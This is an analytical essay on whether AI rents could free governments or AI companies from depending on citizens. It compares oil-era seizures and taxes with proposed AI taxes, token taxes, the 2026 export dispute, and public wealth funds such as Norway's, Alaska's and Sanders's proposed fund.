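Drago and Laine propose three kinds of remedy, which they call avert, diffuse and democratize. To avert is to prevent AI disasters with better defences, such as monitoring sewage for new diseases and using AI to repair insecure software. They fear that governments would centralise control of AI after a disaster, and that a single authority in charge of AI would also control most of the economy.

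The second remedy is to spread AI widely and keep people useful for as long as possible. Developers would build tools that help workers instead of replacing them. In the schooling example, this would keep the gain in output closer to 40 or 80 than to 10. Later, each person might have AI agents that knew her judgment and tastes and earned money for her. The state would tax the person's income, not the agent's activities, so it would again depend on many taxpayers.

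That plan works only if the person keeps a good part of what her agent earns. Suppose the agent earns 100 and the developer charges 90 for the model that runs it. She keeps 10, and a 30 per cent tax on that yields 3, so the government will care more about the developer's taxes than about hers. Drago and Laine therefore support models that anyone can download and run, cheaper computing power and other ways to keep prices down.

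Their third remedy is to strengthen democratic institutions through campaign finance reform, tougher anti-corruption laws, and courts and legislatures that work fast enough to check a government using AI. They also suggest a public wealth fund that would own stakes in highly automated companies and pay citizens a fixed percentage. But like Kulveit and colleagues, they doubt that institutions alone can withstand the change in incentives. They also warn that a country that taxed AI to support its people might fall behind others that did not.

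### States and companies as "powerful actors"

Drago and Laine group states, corporations and bureaucracies together as "powerful actors". The grouping suits their main argument, because any large organisation may lose interest in people who bring it no money. It also leaves open whether officials or AI developers would keep the income from AI.

In the original theory, the rentier is the state, but Drago and Laine give that role to AI companies. They call these companies "the new rentiers" and expect them to collect rents from the whole economy by selling AI to companies and governments. The state they describe is funded by corporate tax and gets its best return from helping AI companies build better models. They add that successful AI companies would have economic power that only states have had before. Officials could then be independent of voters and still depend on the companies. However,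 Drago and Laine also warn that a state in control of advanced AI could dominate everyone else, which would put officials in charge.

Other writers also name both dangers without saying which would prevail. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that AI agents could give a handful of firms unprecedented leverage over the state and give would-be autocrats precise surveillance. *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* argues that the need for computing power has concentrated capital and increased the technology sector's interest in regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over its regulators.

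Drago and Laine come closest to describing a contest between officials and owners in a footnote about Russia. President Boris Yeltsin and the businessmen enriched by privatisation had depended on each other, but Vladimir Putin later freed himself from the constraints the businessmen had imposed.

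## Could governments capture AI rents as they captured oil rents?

Governments of oil-producing countries took most of the oil rents from foreign companies once they could keep the wells running, find buyers for the oil and stop fearing foreign military intervention. Officials who want the income from AI face different conditions.

| Condition | Oil in the 1970s | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Can the asset move? | No. The oil and the wells stay where they are. | A data centre cannot, but its owner can build the next one abroad. A model is a file that its owner can copy. |
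| How long does it last? | Often decades. | A few years for chips, and months for a model's lead over its rivals. |
| Who can run it? | Foreign firms and the local staff they had trained. | Private developers and cloud companies. |
| How many rivals sell the product? | A small group of exporters supplied much of the trade. | Several leading developers compete with free models that are close behind. |
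| Who commands force? | The host governments, once Western powers stopped defending the companies. | Mainly the American and Chinese governments, over firms based in their own countries. |

### Where the data centres are and how long chips last

The US government could reach most of the AI industry under its own laws. *Geopolitics of AI*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI, reports that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But a government that seized every American data centre would still need a foreign supplier to replace the chips, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index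 Report 2026*.

The owners can also build elsewhere. The Carnegie Endowment puts the biggest American technology companies' spending on computing clusters in 2026 at some 670 billion dollars, about 2 per cent of the US economy, and reports that Gulf states are offering energy and capital to attract developers. Its model of these investments, in *The Compute Coalition*, suggests that tax matters less to a company than how soon a site can get electricity. A country that issues permits and grid connections quickly may therefore be able to charge more tax than a slower one.

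Estimates of how long AI chips last vary widely. For five modern chip designs, Epoch AI measured the time from release to last use in training one of the ten largest models of the day. The median was 3.9 years and the longest was 4.5. Older chips can still earn money by running models for users, but Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts the useful life at one to three years, because heavy use wears chips out and newer ones run models four to five times faster.

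Technology companies assume in their accounts that AI chips last five or six years. According to Fortune (2025), the investor Michael Burry estimated that they would understate depreciation by 176 billion dollars between 2026 and 2028, but the research firm Alpine Macro called such fears overstated. Rental prices for older Nvidia chips have since risen, according to Digital Citizen. This increase supports the longer estimates as long as demand stays strong.

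Even a working chip loses importance quickly. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If that continued for five years, the chips sold in a quarter would have about a hundred times as much computing power as those sold in a quarter now.

### Seizing a cluster or taxing it

Suppose a new cluster of chips earns its owner 3 billion dollars a year for five years, after electricity and wages, and then nothing. The chips cost 10 billion dollars, including a normal profit for the owner, or 2 billion for each year of use. The other 1 billion a year is rent. A government that taxes this rent at 60 per cent collects 600 million dollars a year. The owner still gains, so he replaces the chips every five years and the tax revenue continues indefinitely.

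If the government seizes the cluster on its first day and runs it as well as the owner would have, it receives $15 billion over five years. The income then stops because the owner doesn't buy new chips. The tax would have taken 25 years to raise the same amount.

The table varies the asset's lifespan and the government's skill, while keeping the asset's cost at 2 billion dollars per year of use. Each cell shows the total income from seizure and, in brackets, how many years of tax would raise the same amount.

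| Life of the asset | Government earns as much as the owner | Government earns half as much | Government earns a fifth as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $9 billion (15 years) | $4.5 billion (7.5 years) | $1.8 billion (3 years) |
| 5 years | $15 billion (25 years) | $7.5 billion (12.5 years) | $3 billion (5 years) |
| 20 years, like an oilfield | $60 billion (100 years) | $30 billion (50 years) | $12 billion (20 years) |

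A government that can earn only a fifth as much from the chips as their owner gains nothing by seizing them, because taxing the owner would bring in the same amount over the chips' life. A capable government still gains from seizing a cluster that lasts five years, though much less than from seizing an oilfield that lasts twenty. A ruler who expects to fall within five years would take the 15 billion dollars from seizure over the 3 billion in tax.

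A patient government might also seize the income rather than tax it. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a tax of 600 million dollars a year forever is worth 12 billion dollars today, while the five years of seized income are worth 13 billion. But if the owner expanded the cluster so that the tax grew by 5 per cent a year, the tax would be worth more than the seized income after about 23 years.

The government could also replace the chips itself. It would then pay 2 billion dollars a year, earn 3 billion and keep the whole rent. To do better than the tax, it would have to earn more than 2.6 billion dollars a year, or about 87 per cent of what the owner earned. If it earned half as much as the owner, it would lose 500 million dollars a year.

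Seizing one cluster also alarms the owners of others. In a country with ten such clusters, the government might gain 15 billion dollars by seizing one, but if every owner then stopped buying chips, it would eventually lose 6 billion dollars a year in tax.

How well a government could run a cluster is uncertain. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) points out that a buyer of used chips also needs power, cooling, networking and expertise. Officials who took a whole data centre would get all of these except the expertise, and the building and grid connection would outlast the chips. The officials could rent out the computing power or use it to run a free model.

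To stay at the frontier, governments would also need a developer's researchers, who could resign. Bostrom (2025) observes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that, as far as the public knows, no national government runs a leading AI project of its own. If AI systems learned to do most of the research themselves, the researchers would lose some of the protection that being able to resign gives them, and a government that seized the models could get much closer to the 87 per cent.

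### How much rent there is to take

The accounts of Anthropic, a leading American developer, show how hard it would be for a government to live on a tax on AI profits today. In the third quarter of 2026 its revenue was 17 billion dollars, twelve times as much as a year earlier, but it made an operating loss of 567 million. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company mainly blamed computing power bought at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under long contracts. The company would have made an operating profit without 2 billion dollars of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations.

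AI may yield rent even when an AI company is losing money. Anthropic has promised to spend 895.4 billion dollars, mostly on computing, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). It would hardly do so without expecting large profits later. Some of the rent may also be going to its suppliers. When computing power is scarce, chip owners can charge more for the use of their chips, and Nvidia can charge more for the chips it sells. Nvidia's designs provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

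Competition passes another part of the rent to customers. Anthropic told investors that price cuts and discounts had reduced its revenue by about 600 million dollars between the second and third quarters. Its rivals include the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026 the best of these models were on average four months behind the leading closed models. In cybersecurity, the gap was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

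*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that the newest open models can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its business. The investor Tunguz (2026) calculated in July that a typical leading open model was about 15 per cent cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the cheapest about 90 per cent cheaper.

Customers pay Anthropic billions of dollars a month, so even a short lead has value. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply, which keeps prices up. But developers are responding by adding capacity as fast as they can, whereas OPEC members sometimes cut production to raise prices. If supply catches up, much of the rent could disappear.

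Competition between AI developers might benefit citizens by making AI cheaper and spreading the gains among millions of households and firms. A government that wanted a share of those gains would have to tax their spending and profits, so it would again depend on many taxpayers. Competition therefore limits the independence of officials as well as the power of developers.

### Korinek and Lockwood's two stages

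The most detailed plan for taxing an AI economy comes from two economists, Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*. They would tax rents heavily and spare the normal return on capital. In the cluster example, a tax on the 2 billion dollars a year that pays for the chips would discourage the owner from buying more, while a tax on the remaining 1 billion would not. (Korinek holds an unpaid advisory post at Anthropic, which had no say in the paper.)

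The simplest rents to tax come from fixed factors, whose supply nobody can increase. Land is the classic example, and Korinek and Lockwood add radio spectrum, satellite orbits and perhaps unique datasets. They would treat monopoly profits the same way. But it is hard to tell a rent from a reward for risk. In AI development, as in oil exploration, the profits from successes must cover the losses from failures, so a tax office that looked only at successful developers would overestimate the rent.

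In the first stage, AI takes over much of people's work, but people still do most of the consuming. Taxes on wages then raise a shrinking share of output. The largest share a government can raise from labour is (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)), where α is the share of income that goes to capital and ε measures how strongly people cut their work when the tax rises. If ε is 0.5 and α rises from a third to 90 per cent, the maximum falls from half of output to less than a tenth. Output might grow so much that the smaller share is still a larger sum.

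Korinek and Lockwood would replace this revenue mainly with taxes on consumption, which do not penalise saving. They estimate that a consumption tax of about 37.5 per cent could replace all current American taxes. People who live on shares or old wealth would pay the tax when they spend.

Suppose a government pays a jobless citizen 1,000 dollars a month and taxes her spending at 37.5 per cent. She buys goods worth 727 dollars and pays 273 in tax, but that tax only returns part of the government's own money. The net revenue comes from people with other income, chiefly capital owners, so officials would depend on a much smaller group than the shoppers who pay the tax.

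In the second stage, AI systems own most capital and reinvest what they earn, so little of it is spent on consumption. Korinek and Lockwood then recommend taxing the AI capital, including its normal return, which they compare to harvesting a growing tree. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 per cent.

Suppose AI capital of 100 grows to 120 in a year. A 4 per cent tax takes 4.8 and leaves 115.2 to grow, while a 10 per cent tax takes 12 and leaves 108. The higher tax brings in more at first, but after about 14 years the lower one brings in more each year.

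The model assumes that the government can set and collect this rate, and that the AI system cannot leave, hide its capital or finance a friendlier political party. Yet a government in the second stage would draw nearly all its revenue from a few very large taxpayers. It would depend little on its citizens for revenue, as rentier state theory describes, and whoever controlled the AI capital would have strong reason to influence it.

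Others would tax AI sooner or differently. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, by Growiec and colleagues, calculates that a government should start taxing AI when office workers begin to consider switching to manual jobs. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) lists proposals for taxes on wealth, robots and chips. In June 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed an excise tax on data centres, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Korinek and Lockwood would keep taxes on computing hardware mainly for the second stage, because these taxes discourage investment. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Faivre and Cen (2026), warns that any AI tax may be hard to measure, may fall on someone other than the intended payer, or may drive the activity elsewhere.

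### Token taxes

A government can tax the use of AI without calculating anyone's profit. AI models process text in small pieces called tokens, and most of Anthropic's revenue comes from charging for them, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage tax on this charge. The tax would go to the country where the customer is, so a developer couldn't avoid it by moving its data centre.

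A tax on AI revenue, like a royalty on oil, brings in money even when the producer reports a loss, but at present it would not raise much. A 10 per cent tax on Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would raise 1.7 billion dollars, or 6.8 billion over a year if revenue held steady, which is about 0.13 per cent of US federal revenue.

The actual yield would be lower, because Irwin and colleagues follow Korinek and Lockwood in exempting businesses. A household would pay the tax on its chatbot, but a bank that replaced its clerks with AI would not. The exemption avoids discouraging investment, but it leaves untaxed the uses of AI most likely to replace workers and reduce income tax revenue, the problem Irwin and colleagues set out to solve.

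Only the developer can see exactly how many tokens a model has used, because some models produce long hidden reasoning before they answer, and the same sentence can be more tokens in one language or model than in another. The developer could therefore report too few. Irwin and colleagues want cloud companies to check the developers' figures against their own records. If that fails, the government would charge a standard amount for each type of model, an idea they take from Norway's taxation of oil. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model itself. They concede that nobody has yet solved the technical problems of the first two steps.

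The plan also makes the state rely on AI companies to measure the tax their industry owes. Amazon, for example, rents computing power to developers, owns part of Anthropic and sells models that compete with Anthropic's. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own chips would not appear in the cloud records, so Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips.

One proposal is to tax tokens rather than computation, because a developer that halves the computation behind an answer would halve its computation tax, while the number of tokens would stay the same. But the proposed tax is a percentage of the price, so if competition forces the developer to halve its price too, the token tax also falls by half. Only a fixed charge per token would prevent this, and it would be largest relative to price for the cheapest models.

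### What officials can compel

Officials have more power over AI developers than the tax figures suggest. Data centres need land, electricity and permits, and developers need permission to sell abroad. In 2026, the US government used its control over foreign sales against a company valued at nearly a trillion dollars.

The dispute began when Anthropic refused to remove safeguards restricting military use of its models. According to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk in late February, effectively blacklisting it. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. This included the company's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).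 Anthropic responded by switching off its two newest models for every customer, the law firm Greenberg Traurig reports.

Officials did not need shares or a new law to do this. The Pentagon also showed that it could manage without a particular supplier. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, the Pentagon said by mid-June that it had moved at least two thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models and would no longer rely on one provider.

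Other companies did not all side with Anthropic, just as Russia's oil magnates did not unite when the government broke up Yukos. Roytburg cites media reports that Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and that Amazon told the White House, which led to the order. Dozens of security executives did object to the order, partly because companies used the same models to find flaws in their own software.

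The government lifted the order on 30 June, and DW reports that Anthropic agreed to cooperate. The published accounts mention no payment or transfer of shares, so the episode shows that officials can stop a developer's business, but not that they can collect its rents, which is harder. They could use the same threat to demand money, as Libya did with the oil companies in 1970. An American company could challenge such a demand in independent courts, a protection Yukos lacked.

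### What owners can withhold

Under Vernon's obsolescing bargain, the owner of an AI cluster loses bargaining power after buying the chips but regains it each time they need replacing. By the end of year five in the example, the owner has little left for the government to seize, and the government wants another 10 billion dollars of spending. AI investment is already 2 per cent of the economy, so a pause by the largest companies could cause a recession before an election.

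Owners can also make seizure harder in advance. Bostrom wants AI developers to sell shares to investors around the world, including foreign governments, so that many powerful people would lose money if one state confiscated the company. He would also place data centres in several countries. If the United States broke its promises, the other governments could seize the equipment on their territory, or several parties acting together might disable it remotely.

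He sees these measures as protection against a single government controlling AGI, and argues that American nationalisation would exclude about 96 per cent of the world's people from ownership. But he also wants the host government to promise not to impose special punitive taxes. That promise would limit officials' power over the company, but it could also stop elected officials from taxing very large rents for the public.

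Bates and Lien argued, with merchants as their example, that rulers listen most to taxpayers who can move their wealth elsewhere. If citizens lost their wages, this influence could shift from them to AI developers. Officials who had stopped worrying about voters might still consult a few companies before changing a tax or starting a war.

AI developers' threat to leave is weaker in the United States than in most countries. The Gulf states can offer energy and money, but they cannot quickly replace the existing data centres, and American export rules can still apply to a developer's models abroad. A moderate tax on rents would probably not drive the industry out. If officials demanded nearly all the rents, as the oil governments did by 1974, the owners might refuse to buy another generation of chips, and this would become clear within a few years.

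### Governments without a leading developer

Most governments have no leading developer to tax or seize. All the countries outside the United States and China have together received about 18 per cent of AI computing power. Even China has much less AI income to draw on than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

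Suppose a German employer pays 50,000 euros a year for a worker, of which 20,000 goes to the state in taxes and social contributions. The employer replaces her with an American AI model that costs 10,000. His profit rises by 40,000, and a 30 per cent tax on that brings the state 12,000. The state therefore loses 8,000 a year and may also have to support the worker. A 10 per cent token tax would recover 1,000 if it applied to businesses, but the tax that Irwin and colleagues propose would not.

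A country that introduced such a tax might also face retaliation. The United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed the revenue of its internet companies. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act together, as European Union members did when they regulated data and AI. Open-weight models offer another way to keep money in the country. A German firm, for example, can run one without paying an American developer, and the German government can tax the firms and customers that benefit from the savings.

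Officials in these countries would still depend on their citizens, since most of their revenue would come from local spending and profits. They would also depend on foreign suppliers. When the US government restricted Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, customers in other countries lost access for more than two weeks, and their own governments had no part in the decision.

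## Public stakes in AI companies: who would vote the shares and receive the money

A government can also collect AI rents by owning shares in the companies that earn them. In 2026 President Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, proposed some form of public shareholding. Supporters of these plans cite Norway and Alaska, which have invested public oil money for decades under elected governments.

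### Norway's oil fund

Norway was a democracy long before Phillips Petroleum discovered the Ekofisk oilfield in its waters in 1969. Nearly all men had gained the vote in 1898 and women in 1913, and parliament already controlled the budget.

Oil companies in Norway pay 78 per cent tax on their profits, compared with 22 per cent for most other companies. Since 2022 the larger part of this tax has resembled a pure rent tax. The state also owns shares in individual oilfields and two thirds of Equinor, which pays it dividends.

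In the early 1980s Norwegian politicians worried that Statoil, the state oil company, was becoming too rich and independent. In 1985 the state took over a large part of the company's holdings in oil and gas fields, so their income went straight to the treasury. In the same decade Venezuela's state oil company, PDVSA, bought foreign refineries to keep its money away from the government.

Since 1996 Norway has put its net oil income into a public wealth fund, now worth about 2 trillion dollars. The central bank manages the fund and votes its shares, under rules set by the finance ministry. The fund may not hold more than 10 per cent of a listed company's votes and buys shares only abroad, so ministers cannot use it to run Norwegian firms.

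Money leaves Norway's fund only when parliament votes to spend it. Under a 2001 guideline, the government's withdrawals over good and bad years should average no more than the fund's expected return after inflation. The government first estimated that return at 4 per cent a year and lowered the estimate to 3 per cent in 2017. Three per cent of the fund's 2 trillion dollars is 60 billion dollars, or more than 10,000 dollars for each of the country's 5.6 million people. The government spends the money on public services and does not pay it out to individuals.

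Norwegians pay income tax and a 25 per cent value added tax on most purchases, so their officials still need taxpayers. But Parliament could abandon the guideline by a simple majority and use the fund to replace taxes for years. The large parties have so far agreed not to do this. A country with weaker institutions might adopt Norway's rules without showing the same restraint.

### Alaska's dividend

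In 1976 Alaskan voters approved a constitutional amendment that puts at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund. Officials may invest this principal but not spend it, and only another statewide vote could change that. The amendment lets the legislature decide how to use the fund's earnings.

Governor Jay Hammond wanted the fund to pay every resident a yearly dividend, partly so that Alaskans would defend it against politicians. The state paid the first dividend, 1,000 dollars, in 1982. In 1999 the government asked voters whether it could use some of the fund's earnings for public services, and 83 per cent said no.

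The dividend was easier to cut than that vote suggested. After the oil price fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for it in 2016, and residents received 1,022 dollars instead of roughly 2,000. A state senator and two former senators sued. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the dividend, like other spending, needs the legislature's approval every year. A 2018 law let the legislature take about 5 per cent of the fund's value each year to pay for both the dividend and the budget. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship that year after promising larger dividends, but the legislature has continued to set the amount.

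Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, puts the fund at $91 billion and the 2026 dividend at $1,200. Five per cent of the fund would be about $4.5 billion, but paying $1,200 each to some 600,000 recipients costs only $720 million. Most of the rest helps pay for the state government.

Alaska has no state income or sales tax, so its officials can cover a shortfall by cutting the dividend. Cutting it from $2,000 to $1,000 has the same effect on residents as a new $1,000 tax on each recipient, regardless of income or age. Alaskans resisted the cut, as the Kampala experiments would predict, but they had no legal claim to the money because the state constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividends.

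### The Intel stake and the proposals of 2026

In August 2025 the US government acquired about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, paying with 8.9 billion dollars in grants that it had already awarded to the company but not yet handed over. The government has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so the stake gives it little formal control. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) reports that the stake was worth five times its cost by July 2026. Schena counts 30 such deals since January 2025, worth 27 billion dollars. Separate agencies made them, and no rule reserves the income for any particular purpose.

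OpenAI published its own plan in April 2026. Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* quotes its proposal for a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in economic growth from AI. The fund could invest in both AI companies and businesses that use AI, and pay its returns directly to citizens. The plan left open where the fund would get its money. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

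Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had earlier suggested that companies above a certain size pay for such a fund by handing over shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value every year. If a company issued new shares for this purpose and the fund kept them all, the fund would own about 22 per cent of the company after ten years and half of it after 27 or 28.

On 5 June Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies. He named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Altman had already been pitching the idea to officials in private. Trump's cabinet disagreed about who should hold the shares. According to Fortune, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly favoured a public wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump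 Accounts.

In 2025, Congress created Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children. Each account belongs to a child, so officials could not redirect its income as easily as Alaska's legislature redirected the dividend. The Treasury accepts large gifts of company stock for the accounts (*Treasury and IRS to Accept Philanthropic Stock Contributions for Trump Accounts*). But the White House's *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts for America's Kids* (2025) explains that by law the accounts may hold only funds that track the broad American stock market. Congress would have to change the law before an account could hold only AI shares.

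In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 per cent of the company. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* values the stake at $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. Altman reportedly wanted every leading American developer to give the same percentage to a fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund. Quartz (2026) lists Anthropic, Google and Meta among these developers, but says it is not known whether they would agree and that the plan might need an act of Congress.

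Anthropic has been more cautious about a public fund. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes letting people hold stakes in AI companies through their existing investment accounts, even if unemployment is only about 5 per cent. The paper mentions public wealth funds as a possible response to unprecedented unemployment. According to Fortune, the company was not discussing a stake with the administration in June.

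### Sanders's bill for half of the industry

Sanders introduced a far larger plan in the Senate on 18 June, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. It would impose a one-time tax on companies with more than 200 million dollars a year in revenue from AI services, AI data centres, computing equipment for AI or advanced robotics. Each company would pay in newly issued shares, enough to give the government half of the company. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 and give them to the Treasury. An investor with 10 of the original shares would then own 5 per cent of the company instead of 10. Companies that also had other businesses would have to separate them from AI within 90 days.

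A public fund would receive half of every class of shares. If a founder kept control through shares with ten votes each, the fund would receive as many new ones as already existed. With exactly half of the votes, the fund could block any decision that needed a majority, and could pass one with the support of a single other shareholder.

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the shares and choose as many of each company's directors as the holding allowed. The president would appoint the commission's seven members from lists written by the leaders of the Senate and the House of Representatives, and the Senate would have to confirm them. At most four could belong to the same party. A party that held the presidency and both houses could therefore choose a majority of the commission.

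The fund's directors could put worker welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of a company's profits, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. The commission would have to publish its votes at least every quarter.

Senator Sanders's bill for an AI sovereign wealth fund would let Congress decide how much money the public receives. Each year, Congress could spend up to 5 per cent of the fund, minus the fund's costs, on direct payments or on services such as health care and housing. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from the senator's office, says that a 5 per cent annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than 1,000 dollars, but Congress could pay less or nothing, as Alaska's legislature can.

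The bill lists Anthropic among the supporters of a public wealth fund. It quotes the company's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), which presented such funds as an idea for further study and said that its proposals were not necessarily Anthropic's positions.

In a June survey cited by Schena, about seven in ten Americans supported transferring half of AI companies' stock to a public fund. In Congress, Sanders had no official cosponsor when he introduced the bill. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) shows no action since the bill was referred to the Senate Finance Committee that day. The government obtained shares in Intel, but no leading AI developer is known to have given it any.

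### Gulf governments as shareholders

Gulf governments already own shares in American AI developers. MGX, an investment company that Abu Dhabi set up in 2024, has bought shares in OpenAI and xAI. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and the president's brother. Qatar's public wealth fund has invested in Anthropic. Saudi Arabia's public wealth fund owns Humain, an AI company that builds data centres in the kingdom. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both.

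Income from these holdings fits Beblawi's definition of rentier income better than American taxes on AI do, because it comes from abroad and goes directly to the state. It is still small compared with oil income, but it could help ruling families stay independent of taxpayers after oil income declines.

Foreign minority shareholders do not control the companies they invest in, and the United States could freeze their shares in a political dispute. Gulf officials would therefore depend on American officials for part of their income. But a developer that needs billions of dollars for its next data centre has reason to listen to a government that can provide the money, even if that government has few votes.

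### Who would control each holding

| Holding | Who votes the shares | Who receives the money | Who can change the rules | What citizens hold that officials cannot withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's fund | The central bank | The state budget | Parliament | Nothing individually |
| Alaska's fund | Trustees appointed by the governor | The state budget and residents | Voters for the principal, the legislature for the earnings | Protection of the principal, but no right to a dividend |
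| US stake in Intel | The Commerce Department, mostly following Intel's board | The federal government | The administration and Intel, within the law | Nothing |
| Altman's 5 per cent fund | Undecided | Residents, on the Alaskan model | Probably Congress | Undecided |
| Sanders's fund | The commission | Whoever Congress chooses | Congress and the president | Nothing individually |
| AI shares in personal accounts | Usually the managers of the investment funds | The account holder | Congress, for future contributions and taxes | Shares protected by property law |
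| Gulf state funds | Officials chosen by the rulers | The state | The rulers | Nothing |

Only personal accounts would give citizens property of their own. That property would still be safe only if courts enforced citizens' rights against the government, and property law did not protect the owners of Yukos. But a government that confiscated shares from millions of voters would face much more resistance than one that bankrupted a single unpopular company.

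Families with these accounts would still receive money from the shares without voting them, as members of pension funds do. An index fund's managers normally vote its shares, so a few investment firms could have more influence over the developers than millions of families.

### Trammell and Ho on income and capital

In *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell and the researcher Anson Ho order such proposals by how much control they give citizens over capital. They place a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, near the bottom because citizens can influence the companies that pay for it only by electing politicians who tax and regulate them. A public wealth fund adds a shareholder's powers, and its dividends keep arriving if the company moves abroad. Personal shares let citizens vote and collect dividends without going through the state.

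In the strongest form of ownership that Trammell and Ho describe, citizens would own machines or buildings and have a switch to shut them down. People whose labour had no value could then withhold their machines, as strikers withhold their labour. Trammell and Ho present this partly to illustrate their reasoning, and they warn of immense risks in fitting critical infrastructure with a means of destroying it.

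PDVSA's strikers lost their pay, and the government replaced them. A shut-off right might give people more power than a strike, because the government would have to repair or replace the machine. The government could also order the manufacturer to remove the switches or arrest people who used them. Whether it succeeded would depend on how many people held switches and whether the police obeyed.

The case for giving citizens capital starts from the fear that a state will stop paying people whose work it no longer needs. Trammell and Ho think this fear may be "too fatalistic", because rich countries already support many elderly, disabled and destitute people. Each wealthy taxpayer keeps contributing because the legal system, which the others fund, punishes anyone who stops. But this arrangement could break down if the wealthy agreed on different terms.

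Cash payments let people choose what they need most, and those who want the security of owning capital could use the money to buy it. Trammell and Ho give several reasons why the state might hand out shares anyway. People who are used to living on wages may save too little. A large fund can invest more cheaply and buy into private companies that small investors cannot. Widespread ownership may also protect people who own nothing, by making it harder for a few very rich people to dominate politics.

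Russia's experience supports the worry that people would sell their shares. In the early 1990s the government gave citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many poor Russians sold their vouchers cheaply, and managers and investors accumulated them. Rules against selling could prevent this, but they would also stop a family from selling its shares in an emergency.

The ordering assumes that a public fund gives its power to citizens. Trammell and Ho write, more cautiously, that such funds give more control to "the citizenry, or at least the state". The difference is crucial in an autocracy. A ruler who taxes private companies to pay a basic income still has to deal with their owners, but if he owns the companies through a public fund, he has both the income and the shareholder votes. Replacing the basic income with such a fund could therefore leave his citizens with less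 power.

### What a 5 or 50 per cent stake would earn

Sanders's office estimates that a 50 per cent stake in the affected companies would be worth 7 trillion dollars, so the companies would be worth 14 trillion in total. The calculations below use the bill's annual payout of 5 per cent of the stake's value and leave out administrative costs. They divide this income among about 340 million people and compare it with federal revenue of 5.2 trillion dollars in 2025.

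| Holding | Value | Yearly income | Compared with federal revenue | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $2.1 billion | 0.04% | $6 |
| 50 per cent of OpenAI | $426 billion | $21.3 billion | 0.4% | $63 |
| 5 per cent of all the companies | $700 billion | $35 billion | 0.7% | $103 |
| 50 per cent of all the companies | $7 trillion | $350 billion | 6.7% | $1,029 |

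A 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would pay each American about the price of a sandwich. A stake in half of the AI industry would bring in a noticeable amount, but less than the federal government already collects in corporate tax.

The fund would also need cash to make its payments. Companies pay the same dividend on every share of a given class, so they would have to pay out 700 billion dollars a year for the fund to receive 350 billion. Large American companies pay dividends of little more than 1 per cent of their market value, and a developer spending heavily on growth may pay none. At 1 per cent, the fund would receive 70 billion dollars, or about 206 dollars per person. Under the bill, payments to the public must not require the fund to sell its shares. The commission could use its votes to demand higher dividends, but these would leave the companies with less money for chips and research.

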